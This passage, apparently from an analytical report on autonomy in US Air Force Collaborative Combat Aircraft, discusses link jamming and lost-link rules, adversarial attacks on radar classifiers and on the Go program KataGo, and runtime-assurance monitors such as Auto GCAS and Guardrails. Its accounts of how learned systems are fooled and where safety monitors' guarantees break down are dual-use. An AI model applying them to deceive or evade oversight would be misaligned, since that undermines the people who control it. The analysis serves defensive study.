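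An enemy could also attack the software before it reaches the aircraft. Six companies may sell the Air Force mission autonomy, and each will rely on outside libraries and tools. A CCA can refuse to run any program without a valid signature, but the signature shows only who approved the program. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders altered a company's software while it was being built, and the company then signed it and delivered it to thousands of customers. An independent team would have a good chance of catching such a change by rebuilding the program from the same source code and comparing the results. Engineers can also limit what any one program controls. If a small separate program checks the pilot's signature before releasing a weapon, corrupted mission software cannot fire by itself, though it could still send the pilot a false description of the target.

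### Links in the flight tests of 2026

Most public progress in 2026 has been in getting commands from a cockpit to a drone at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that an F-22 flew with a surrogate drone in February. In May, General Atomics announced that a pilot in an F-35 had commanded its MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone standing in for a CCA. The magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reports that the F-35 was on the ground. Airforce Technology's *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* adds that the pilot used a tablet, the flight lasted three and a half hours, and the system had secure links both within and beyond the line of sight. The article does not mention message losses, delays or jamming, so the test shows that the equipment can work together but gives little evidence of how hard the link would be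 to break.

Crewed fighters first flew beside the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A in the summer, but did not control them. An F-22 first controlled a CCA in flight in early October. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, writes that the Air Force will at first pair CCAs only with the F-22, which makes the F-22's limited connections to other aircraft more important. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that CCAs running Shield AI's Hivemind flew in formation and carried out long-range air combat tactics in November. If formations like this come to depend on messages between the drones, an enemy will have more links to attack.

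The engineers involved consider the links an unsolved problem. Maj. Trent McMullen, whose unit at Eglin flies two XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for CCAs, told the panel covered by Aerospace America that creating AI agents had been easier than fitting them to older hardware, data links and requirements written without autonomy in mind.

### When the link fails

The CCA first has to decide whether the link has failed. Suppose the fighter sends a short signal every second and 10 percent of these are lost at random. If the CCA declared the link lost after three misses in a row, it would be wrong about three times an hour. Waiting for ten misses would almost eliminate these false alarms. But if jamming blocked half the signals, even ten misses in a row would occur nearly twice an hour. Real jamming also tends to block signals in bursts, which makes long gaps more common. A longer wait avoids needless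 reactions but leaves the CCA following old orders for longer.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for ‘tethered’ and ‘untethered’ CCA drone operations*, Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, then head of the Air Force Test Center, asked whether an aircraft that loses its link should go home or move to a position where it can reconnect. Returning is the simplest choice and already a common feature of drones, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* notes. It prevents unapproved attacks, but it lets an enemy remove an aircraft from the battle by jamming alone, and an enemy who knows the rule can wait along the route home.

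Continuing the last order keeps the CCA useful. This is reasonable for photographing an airfield but dangerous for an attack, because friendly aircraft may have entered the area since the pilot gave the order. A third choice is to set limits before take-off on where the CCA may go, for how long, and what it may do without contact. These limits can tighten the longer contact is lost. The CCA might carry on as before for the first ten seconds, then hold its fire and fly towards the fighter's expected position, and after several minutes go home by one of several routes. The limits need care because an enemy can choose which rule the aircraft follows by timing the jamming.

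Weapons policy narrows these options. On the panel, Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said that Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. Operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the weapon, and McMullen's team makes its agents request permission even for simulated shots. The January 2023 version of the directive requires only appropriate human judgement. A weapon must stop or request further input if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended. The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, although most need approval from senior officials. If a CCA lost contact a few seconds after the pilot approved a shot, completing that shot would probably comply with the directive, but a CCA that chose a new target after losing contact would need approval as a different kind of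 weapon.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described a stricter practice in September 2024. Breaking Defense reported him as saying that armed CCAs had to be under "tight control", partly through line-of-sight communications, and would return to base by default if they lost contact. He left office in January 2025, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the production aircraft will do.

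### The argument over tethering

Browne and colleagues regard Kendall's position as a retreat. They write that Air Force leaders in early 2023 wanted CCAs to fly "untethered with a high level of autonomy", and that 18 months later the whole concept depended on a human nearby. Their account of the 2023 position is unfair, because the DefenseScoop report they cite says that CCAs had to operate both tethered and untethered. Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe of Air Combat Command, asked at the same event whether CCAs would be tethered or carry out their own missions, answered "Yes", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The generals had also said in their 2022 briefing that a human would approve the use of weapons for the foreseeable future.

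The position still changed. In 2023 Jobe said that planning, rules of engagement and autonomy would keep CCAs effective when jamming cut off the human, whereas Kendall's default in 2024 was to send them home. Both positions could hold if the first applied to scouting and the second to attacks, but Kendall's words about taking the aircraft "out of the fight" suggest he knew the rule would mean losing their help in combat.

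Browne and his co-authors object that tethering gives up independence in exactly the conditions where it was supposed to matter, and that it adds to the pilot's work. They also argue that it makes the controlling fighter an attractive target, because shooting it down or jamming its link disables several aircraft at once. Finally, they say tethering may invalidate earlier studies of how many CCAs the Air Force needs, if those studies assumed aircraft that could fight alone. That concern is fair, though the officers do not show that any particular study made that assumption.

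A short, directional link is very hard to jam. In the example above, with the fighter and CCA 20 kilometres apart and the jammer 100 kilometres away, the signal has a 14 dB margin over the jamming. If the CCA's antenna also reduces the jamming by 20 dB, the margin rises to 34 dB, and the enemy would need an effective power of about 25 megawatts instead of 10 kilowatts to remove it. A transmitter that strong would be easy to locate, and some missiles can home in on jamming. Browne and his co-authors write as though jamming could send whole formations home, but that looks unlikely unless the enemy uses large jammers or flies smaller ones much closer.

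The reply weakens as the CCA flies further ahead of the fighter. A spacing of 20 kilometres is enough for two aircraft to locate a target well by triangulation, but it keeps the pilot fairly close to the danger. If the CCA and the jammer are both 100 kilometres from the fighter, the margin falls to zero without the directional antenna and to 20 dB with it. The link then depends on the antenna, which the aircraft's own wing or body may block during hard turns. Keeping a robust link to a CCA far ahead of its pilot will therefore take good antennas on a cheap aircraft.

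A strong link does not solve the problem of losing the controlling fighter. Kendall said the Air Force had once planned on three to five CCAs per fighter and was considering more. If one fighter controls five and the enemy shoots it down, a strict return-to-base rule removes six aircraft from the battle. The natural remedy is to let another pilot take over the five, which the 2022 briefing described as an ordinary function. That pilot would need the right keys, a working link to each CCA and enough spare attention. The CCAs would also need a rule for deciding when their first controller was gone, strict enough that an enemy could not trigger a handover just by jamming the link for a few seconds.

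## Deception of learned perception and tactics

An enemy can deceive a CCA without interfering with its data links, because its sensors measure whatever the enemy puts in front of them. Air forces have used decoys against radar since the Second World War. Learned software adds a newer weakness. A neural network may misclassify a vehicle after a change a person would hardly notice, and learned piloting software may lose to odd tactics that a competent human would beat. Browne and colleagues call today's AI systems "unacceptably brittle" under such attacks and list this as their third barrier to autonomy in combat.

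### Why small changes can fool a network

Training adjusts a network until its answers are right for the training examples, but it does not directly determine the answers for other inputs. A radar picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 16,384 numbers, and a few thousand training pictures cover a tiny share of the possible combinations. The network usually classifies ordinary new pictures correctly because they resemble the training pictures, but an attacker can search for pictures that it misclassifies.

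The large number of pixels helps the attacker. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have an average size of 0.01. If the attacker changes every pixel by 8/255, or about 3 percent of the scale, always in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by

16,384 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 5.1

Faint changes chosen to lower a summed score can take it from 4.6, or 99 percent confidence that a contact is hostile, to −0.5, or 37 percent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.04. One leading explanation for why deep networks share this weakness is that, though far more complicated, they behave much like this sum when the changes are small. People recognise a vehicle largely by its shape, which such faint changes leave intact.

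An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a set limit, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, give the standard mathematical form, which looks for the worst such input:

x̃ = arg max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, f is the classifier, and L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The limit ε is the most the attacker may change each pixel, which Wickramasinghe and colleagues set at 8/255. A fixed limit lets researchers compare defences, but an enemy does not have to respect it. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that people already find radar pictures hard to read, so an attacker has less need to make the changes subtle.

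### The evidence from radar pictures

Browne and his co-authors take their military example from *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (Peng and colleagues, 2022), which concerns synthetic aperture radar. This radar combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a picture of the ground. The researchers, from a Chinese defence university, used simulated pictures to develop a single pattern of faint changes, none larger than 16/255. They then added it to 1,000 pictures of military vehicles that eight networks had all classified correctly. They had no access to these networks or their training data when developing the pattern, yet the networks misclassified an average of 64.6 percent of the altered pictures. Browne and his co-authors wrongly give this average as "up to 64 percent" and date it to 2024.

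The average covers large differences between networks. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, uniform random noise with the same limit fooled the eight networks about 27 percent of the time on average, and one of them 73 percent. Part of the result therefore comes from networks that handle any noise badly, which is an easier fault to fix. Random noise never fooled AConvNet, a network built for radar pictures, but one version of the designed pattern fooled it 38 percent of the time. The attacker also had little control over which wrong answers the networks gave. One network misclassified 88 of 100 pictures of an anti-aircraft gun, 62 of them as T-72 tanks.

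Newer types of neural network are still vulnerable. *MAS-PD* (2025) reports an attack that succeeded 69 percent of the time on average against vision transformers and 67 percent against older convolutional networks.

### Attacks that have to work outside the computer

These are digital attacks, in which researchers edit the numbers in an image file. An enemy who could edit images inside a CCA's computer would have simpler ways to harm the aircraft. A physical attack has to change the scene itself, and the change must still be effective in the image that reaches the network. *ULAN* (2022) states that existing attacks easily fail when the full pattern does not reach the network. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues added noise resembling the natural graininess of radar images, the success rate of one version of their pattern, averaged over the eight networks, fell from 62 to 47 percent.

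Camera images lose fine detail with distance. If each pixel covers a tenth of a milliradian, it spans 2 metres at a range of 20 kilometres, and any painted pattern finer than that blurs into an average colour. At 2 kilometres it spans 20 centimetres, so a large pattern could survive. But at long range the classifier also receives very little information, so a crude disguise may be enough to fool it.

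Motion also makes physical attacks harder, because the view changes as the two aircraft turn. Browne et al. cite an experiment in which small stickers on a stop sign made a network classify it as a speed limit sign with over 90 percent confidence. The experiment shows that physical attacks can work, but a road sign is flat, fixed and close to the camera, which helps the attacker.

For radar, most proposed physical attacks use corner reflectors, simple metal shapes that return a strong echo. Their effect depends on the radar's viewing direction, which earlier studies assumed the attacker knew. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption and still fooled AConvNet 69.1 percent of the time with four simulated reflectors on and around a vehicle, though their attacker had full access to the network. They also report that physical attacks on radar recognition systems have been tested only in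 simulation. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes designing attacks that are both effective and suited to radar images as an open problem.

All of these radar studies concern images of the ground or the sea. They are most relevant to CCAs on strike and reconnaissance missions, and provide little evidence of how easily an enemy could fool a classifier that identifies other aircraft. A stealthy fighter would also have good reason not to carry reflectors, which would make it visible from much further away.

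### Decoys and false returns

Decoys are much older, and they also defeat conventional software. A decoy gives off or reflects real signals that resemble those of a target, so a person looking at the same data may fall for it too. A corner reflector works well as a decoy because its echo is far larger than its size suggests. With three triangular faces whose inner edges have length a, its apparent area on a radar of wavelength λ is at most

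4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a reflector with 30-centimetre edges has an apparent area of about 38 square metres, more than many fighters.

A jammer can create false radar returns without any physical object. If it records a radar pulse and sends back a copy 10 microseconds after the real echo, the radar shows a second target 1.5 kilometres further away. The jammer can also draw a tracker off the real aircraft by starting with almost no delay and increasing it slowly. The tracker follows because each false reading falls inside its gate, as a reading from a nearby wingman can.

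Adversarial examples and decoys need different remedies. An adversarial example leaves enough evidence in the sensor data that a better-trained network could classify it correctly. A good decoy removes that evidence from one sensor's data, so more training on that data won't help and the aircraft needs another kind of measurement. Chaff, for example, is a cloud of metal strips that gives a strong radar echo but slows down almost at once in the air, so a radar that measures speed can reject it. A small decoy missile may match a fighter's echo and speed, but one that also matches its heat and shape is harder to build.

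### Robust training and certified bounds

The best-established defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network trains on the worst altered pictures that an attack program can find:

min over θ of E [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum finds the altered picture, and the outer minimum adjusts the network's weights θ to classify it correctly. If the search takes ten steps, each round of training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that the network often has to be wider or deeper, which slows it down in use. That is a problem on a small jet. They reduced this slowdown by removing the least useful parts of robust networks, which made the networks up to 18.3 times smaller and let them run with up to 3.1 times less arithmetic, while robustness stayed within a chosen tolerance.

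Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In a widely copied 2018 experiment on small photographs, with a budget of 8/255, Madry and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from about 4 to 46 percent, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95 to 87 percent. Later networks have passed 70 percent under attack, which still leaves more than a quarter of the altered pictures misclassified. The training also covers only changes within the budget, so a network trained this way may still fail against a reflector that turns a dark pixel bright, a change far larger than 8/255.

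A certified bound offers a guarantee against every change up to a given size, including attacks that nobody has invented. One method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes a majority vote. If a fraction p of the copies get the same answer, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. This is the size of the change to the whole picture, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing every pixel of a 128 by 128 picture by 8/255 has a size of 4.0, so the guarantee covers only about a seventh of the usual budget.

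More noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes but make the pictures harder to classify. Classifying a thousand noisy copies also takes a thousand times as much computing as classifying one picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who made the method practical in 2019, could guarantee the right answer for 49 percent of a standard set of photographs, against changes of size 0.5. Formal verification can sometimes prove similar bounds directly. Both methods guarantee only that changes within the bound will not alter the network's answer, so a network that mistakes a decoy for a tank may be certified to make the same mistake on slightly altered versions of the picture.

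### Unfamiliar inputs and second sensors

Another approach is to detect inputs that differ too much from the training data and refuse to classify them. A monitor can measure how far a new picture's features lie from those of the training pictures and raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common unfamiliar objects are. For example, a monitor might catch 95 percent of unfamiliar objects and raise a false alarm for 5 percent of familiar ones. If one contact in a hundred is unfamiliar, as might happen in peacetime, only 16 percent of its alarms are correct. If the enemy brings out new equipment in war and one contact in five is unfamiliar, 83 percent are correct.

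A monitor cannot flag an object that the software never detects. Browne et al. describe Marines who defeated a DARPA surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box, carrying branches or turning somersaults. If the system registered no person, a monitor would have had no detection to check. An attacker who knows about the monitor can also look for inputs that fool both it and the classifier. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors of adversarial examples in this way.

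Checking one sensor against another can make deception harder, but the benefit depends on what the enemy wants. Suppose a deception fools the radar classifier 60 percent of the time and the infrared classifier 20 percent, independently. If a CCA asks permission to fire only when both classify a contact as hostile, an enemy who wants it to attack a friendly aircraft must fool both, which works 12 percent of the time. An enemy who wants to avoid being shot needs to fool only one, which works 68 percent of the time. In practice, the failures may not be independent, because one decoy can carry both a radar reflector and a heat source.

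### Tactics that beat a stronger player

An opponent who discovers a flaw in a learned pilot's tactics can exploit it even if the pilot's sensors are perfect. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to defeat one particular opponent. Its performance gives a lower bound on that opponent's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible counter-strategy does against that opponent than equilibrium play guarantees.

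The best-known case is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97 percent of games, at least 47 percentage points above the win rate of about half expected in an even game.

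The opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The opponent was weak by ordinary standards and lost to human amateurs. Browne and his co-authors mistakenly credit the 97 percent win rate to amateur players, but trained programs won those games. However, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help, so the trick is nearly as simple as the officers suggest.

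Wang and colleagues needed to run KataGo as often as they liked, but they did not need its internal weights. The program they trained to beat it won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games against two other strong Go programs that it had never played. Secrecy would therefore help protect a CCA's tactics until the enemy recovered a working copy of the software from a wreck. It would help less against people, because human players have since used the same trick against several other Go programs.

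### What happened to the defended versions

KataGo's developer began training it against the trick in December 2022 by starting about one practice game in a thousand from a position where the trick was already under way, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The original attack soon stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new opponents against this version of KataGo and two other defences. The table gives the results and the number of positions the defender examined before each move. About 64 are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

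| Defence | Older attacks won | A newly trained attack won | Attacker's computing, compared with the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples (December 2023 version) | No games | 91% at 512 positions | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% at 512 positions | Under 5% |
| Vision transformer instead of convolutional network | 2.5% at 512 positions | 78% at 65,536 positions | Not given |

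Looking further ahead made KataGo less vulnerable, but attacks still succeeded. FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Beyond the Board*, reports that another new attack on the December 2023 version won 65 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions and 27 percent when it examined 65,536. After KataGo's developer added examples of two of these attacks to its training, the researchers found one more, which beat the May 2024 version 56 percent of the time at 65,536 positions. They tested no newer version, so KataGo may have improved since.

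Most of the new attacks were variations on the original ring. People can explain to a novice how to defend against all of them, but networks trained on many examples did not learn a rule that covered the next variation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but finding attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as the defence itself.

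Testing a system against known attacks gives weak assurance. Robustness is a system's performance against the worst attack an enemy can make, so its score against the attacks already tried is only an upper limit. A defended version of the Go program KataGo looked perfect against the original attack but lost nine games in ten to a new one. The enemy can also choose an attack after the air force has chosen its defence.

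Training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never face strategies unlike its own. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes methods that vary the opponents and the environment together, and others that search for situations in which a policy fails. Tseng and colleagues also consider population methods promising but did not test them.

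Heron's dogfighting agent, Falco, took a step in this direction by training against a league of 102 others. But in the AlphaDogfight Trials it faced only rival agents and one human pilot, none of whom had trained specifically to exploit it. Results from such contests can be misleading. In a card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The exact gap is uncertain because the experiment used only one training run per defence.

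### Is brittleness a core limitation?

Browne and his co-authors count this weakness among the "core limitations of a family of technologies". Their view has some support, since researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2014 and have found no general fix. Go should have been one of the easiest places to find a fix, because the rules are fixed, the program has complete information and it normally plays far above human level.

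Their critics can answer that physics limits an attacker in the air. Nobody can alter each pixel of a distant aircraft's image, and a disguise that works on radar from one angle may fail from another or in infrared. This answer is fairly strong for perception. The 64.6 percent figure comes from edited pictures of ground vehicles, and nobody has yet publicly demonstrated a physical attack on radar recognition, so the figure is not an estimate of how often an enemy could fool a CCA. Ordinary decoys are probably the more urgent threat to a CCA's sensors, and they threaten crewed fighters too.

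Physics protects learned tactics much less than learned perception. KataGo lost to opponents that made only legal moves, even though it had an accurate view of every stone. An enemy pilot can likewise fly any manoeuvre the aircraft allows, and better sensors would only report it more accurately. The practical obstacle is finding tactics that work. Wang and colleagues' program could lose any number of games while it learned, but an enemy air force would lose aircraft. To practise in simulation instead, it would need a captured copy of the software or a good imitation. The Go result is a warning about CCAs, but no public study shows how easily a trained opponent could beat a learned fighter pilot.

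A flaw in a CCA's tactics could spread further than a human pilot's mistake because every aircraft with the same software would share it. Pilots also have habits an enemy can exploit, but their habits differ, and they can discuss a strange defeat soon afterwards. Because a CCA's mission software is separate from its flight software, the Air Force should be able to correct a known flaw across the fleet quickly. In Go, however, each correction worked only until somebody trained a new opponent. An air force could reduce the risk by giving aircraft in the same formation different mission software, but it would then have to test and maintain more than one program.

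## Keeping a learned controller within safe limits in flight

Engineers are unlikely to find every flaw in a learned policy before it flies, so they need a way to stop a bad command in the air. With runtime assurance, the policy proposes a command and a simpler monitor predicts whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying it out. If it could not, the system adjusts the command or replaces it with a backup manoeuvre. The US Air Force has used such a system for more than a decade to check commands from human pilots rather than from an unverified policy.

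### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. In September 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

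Auto GCAS first saved a pilot during a steep strafing attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a later case from May 2016, when a student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. His jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

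Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the two counts date from different times. Either count is good evidence that a simple monitor can take control from a pilot at the right moment. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions, but the number of saves can't confirm this because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent.

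The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would lose the system's protection if they switched it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, engineers decided that the system should act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can turn it off, or choose a "min" mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

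### Acting before the limit

Suppose a CCA must stay above 300 metres and is descending at 100 metres per second. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g of net upward acceleration after gravity, or 39.2 m/s². The height the aircraft loses before it stops descending is

v² / (2a) = 100² / (2 × 39.2) ≈ 128 m

The pull must therefore begin by 428 metres. At 350 metres the aircraft still obeys the limit but can no longer avoid breaking it. Engineers call the states that obey the limit now the constraint set, and the smaller group from which the aircraft can go on obeying it a safe set. In this example, with H as the altitude, a descending aircraft is in the safe set when

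H − 300 − v² / (2a) ≥ 0

A real monitor also needs margins, so the table includes half a second for the software and controls to respond and 20 metres for altitude error.

| Descent rate | Height needed to stop | Pull must start by | With margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 32 m | 332 m | 377 m |
| 100 m/s | 128 m | 428 m | 498 m |
| 200 m/s | 510 m | 810 m | 930 m |
| 300 m/s | 1,148 m | 1,448 m | 1,618 m |

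Doubling the descent rate quadruples the height needed to stop. The student's F-16 fell at more than 270 metres per second on average, so it would have needed over 900 metres by this calculation. An inverted aircraft also has to roll upright before it pulls, and it loses another 100 metres or more if the roll takes a second at 100 metres per second. The margins cannot simply be generous, because they all have to fit within the 1.5 seconds that F-16 pilots will tolerate, which is 150 metres at 100 metres per second.

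The formula is short because the example has only one limit and one direction of motion. For a real aircraft over hills, nobody can write down the whole safe set in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and check whether the simulated path stays within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit definition of the safe set, and Auto GCAS works this way. A longer simulation can find more ways to recover, but its predictions become less accurate.

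The safety argument depends only on the monitor, the backup manoeuvre and the model of the aircraft, so engineers do not have to analyse the neural network or repeat the argument when they retrain the network. This suits the Air Force's plan to change mission software often while leaving flight software unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it.

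### Switching to a backup or making the smallest change

The simplest monitors switch. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the rule as

u = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u = u_b otherwise

Here u_des is the main controller's requested command, u_b is the backup's command, and u is the command that reaches the aircraft. A switching monitor is relatively easy to check, but it can switch back and forth rapidly at the edge of the safe set, which wears out the controls. A learned policy could make this worse because it will probably command the same dive again if its inputs have barely changed, while a pilot who has just felt an automatic pull-up will probably stop diving. A latched monitor avoids rapid switching by keeping the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds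 its manoeuvre until the jet is clear of the ground.

An optimising monitor looks for the safe command closest to the one the controller wanted. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) the rule is

minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i

The conditions BC_i usually come from a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. A common condition is

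dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

Suppose h is the distance to a geofence, a boundary in the air that the aircraft must not cross, and γ is 0.1 per second. An aircraft 1,000 metres from the fence may then approach it at up to 100 metres per second, and one 500 metres away at up to 50 metres per second. At the fence, the aircraft may not move any closer. Because the limit tightens gradually, the monitor can begin with small corrections.

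Choosing h is difficult. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) first used a formula that contained the aircraft's velocity but not its bank angle. It worked when the simulated aircraft had to avoid another one. At a geofence, however, the monitor could not command a roll to turn the aircraft, so it slowed the aircraft until it stopped in mid-air. The aircraft stayed on the right side of the fence, but a real jet would have stalled long before stopping. The team then added a penalty for any difference between the actual turn rate and a safe one. This allowed the monitor to use roll, and the simulated aircraft avoided the other aircraft and turned to fly along two fences.

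The same study tested the improved monitor with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which flew a detailed simulation of the X-62A, the Air Force's F-16 testbed. When another aircraft appeared on a collision course, the monitor changed the network's commands and the two aircraft did not collide. This is direct evidence that a monitor designed on a simple model can supervise a learned controller on a more realistic model.

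The evidence covers a single scenario, and the network only had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, which is much easier than fighting. The monitor's formula also uses the other aircraft's exact position and velocity. The method did not formally guarantee that its commands would stay within the aircraft's capabilities. Molnar and colleagues instead tuned it until the simulated X-62A stayed within its limits on speed, angle of attack and other quantities.

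### Guardrails

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a method that blends the pilot's command with the backup's, and its flight tests on the X-62A. Singletary runs 3Laws, which develops safety software for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the results.

The designers supply a model of the aircraft, a safety function h that is zero or positive while the aircraft obeys its limits, and a backup controller. They also need a small region, the backup safe set, which lies within the limits and which the aircraft never leaves while the backup is flying it. A second function, h_b, is zero or positive inside that region. The software simulates the backup for T seconds from the current state x and calculates

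h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }

where φ_b(θ, x) is the simulated state after θ seconds. The right-hand term is the smallest margin along the simulated path, and the left-hand term checks that the path ends in the backup safe set. If h_I is zero or more, the backup can still bring the aircraft home within its limits. All such states form the implicit safe set.

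The command that reaches the aircraft is

u = (1 − λ) · u_des + λ · u_b, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h_I))

The factor λ is the backup's share of the command, and β sets how close the aircraft gets to the limit before the backup takes over. In the invented example below, h_I is measured in metres, β is 0.01 per metre, and the backup commands 3 g to stay above a minimum altitude.

| Margin h_I | λ | Result if the pilot commands 0 g | Result if the pilot commands 4 g |
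|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.01 | 0.02 g | 4.0 g |
| 100 m | 0.37 | 1.1 g | 3.6 g |
| 50 m | 0.61 | 1.8 g | 3.4 g |
| 0 m | 1 | 3 g | 3 g |

A switching monitor would pass on the 0 g command until the last moment and then jump to 3 g, whereas Guardrails makes the change gradually. Its disadvantage, shown in the last column, is that it weakens even a hard pull away from the floor, at least until the aircraft starts to move away, because λ depends on where the aircraft is and how it is moving but not on what the pilot is asking for. An optimising monitor would leave that pull unchanged. But blending needs much less computing than optimising, because the software never has to work out how h_I changes with each part of the aircraft's state. Also, if the pilot's and the backup's commands are both within the range the controls can deliver, any blend of them normally is too.

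Singletary and colleagues present a theorem that an aircraft starting in the implicit safe set never leaves it, whatever the pilot or AI commands. As the aircraft nears the edge of the set, λ approaches 1 and control passes to the backup, which by definition can keep the aircraft inside.

The theorem assumes that the real aircraft moves as the model predicts and that the software has the aircraft's exact state. It also assumes that the backup safe set has been chosen correctly, and that a tiny change in the aircraft's state never makes the desired command jump. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the last condition, but a selector that switches between specialist policies, as PHANG-MAN's did, might not.

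On the X-62A, the backup was a level turn of up to 180 degrees, to the left or right, whichever was shorter. A level turn takes the aircraft away from a fence while keeping it between a floor and a ceiling. The design assumed that the aircraft was upright, which is reasonable for these tests, but a dogfighting aircraft is often upside down and would need a different backup.

### The X-62A flights of September 2024

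The Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break the limits.

In one test, the load limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled much harder than they allowed. In another, Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet without ever taking full control, while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying along the boundary, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the fence.

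The hardest tests combined all three kinds of limit. In one, the pilot descended towards the floor while approaching the fence, and Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it out. A level turn at that bank needs about 3.9 g, so the jet had almost no room left under its 4 g limit. The pilot flew away, regained full control, then rolled the other way and flew at the fence again with the nose down.

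Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The altitude and geofence limits held throughout, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the commanded load, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. A larger margin would probably fix this. The overshoot was harmless here, but it shows that a small error in the model can cause an aircraft to exceed a limit despite a mathematical guarantee that it won't.

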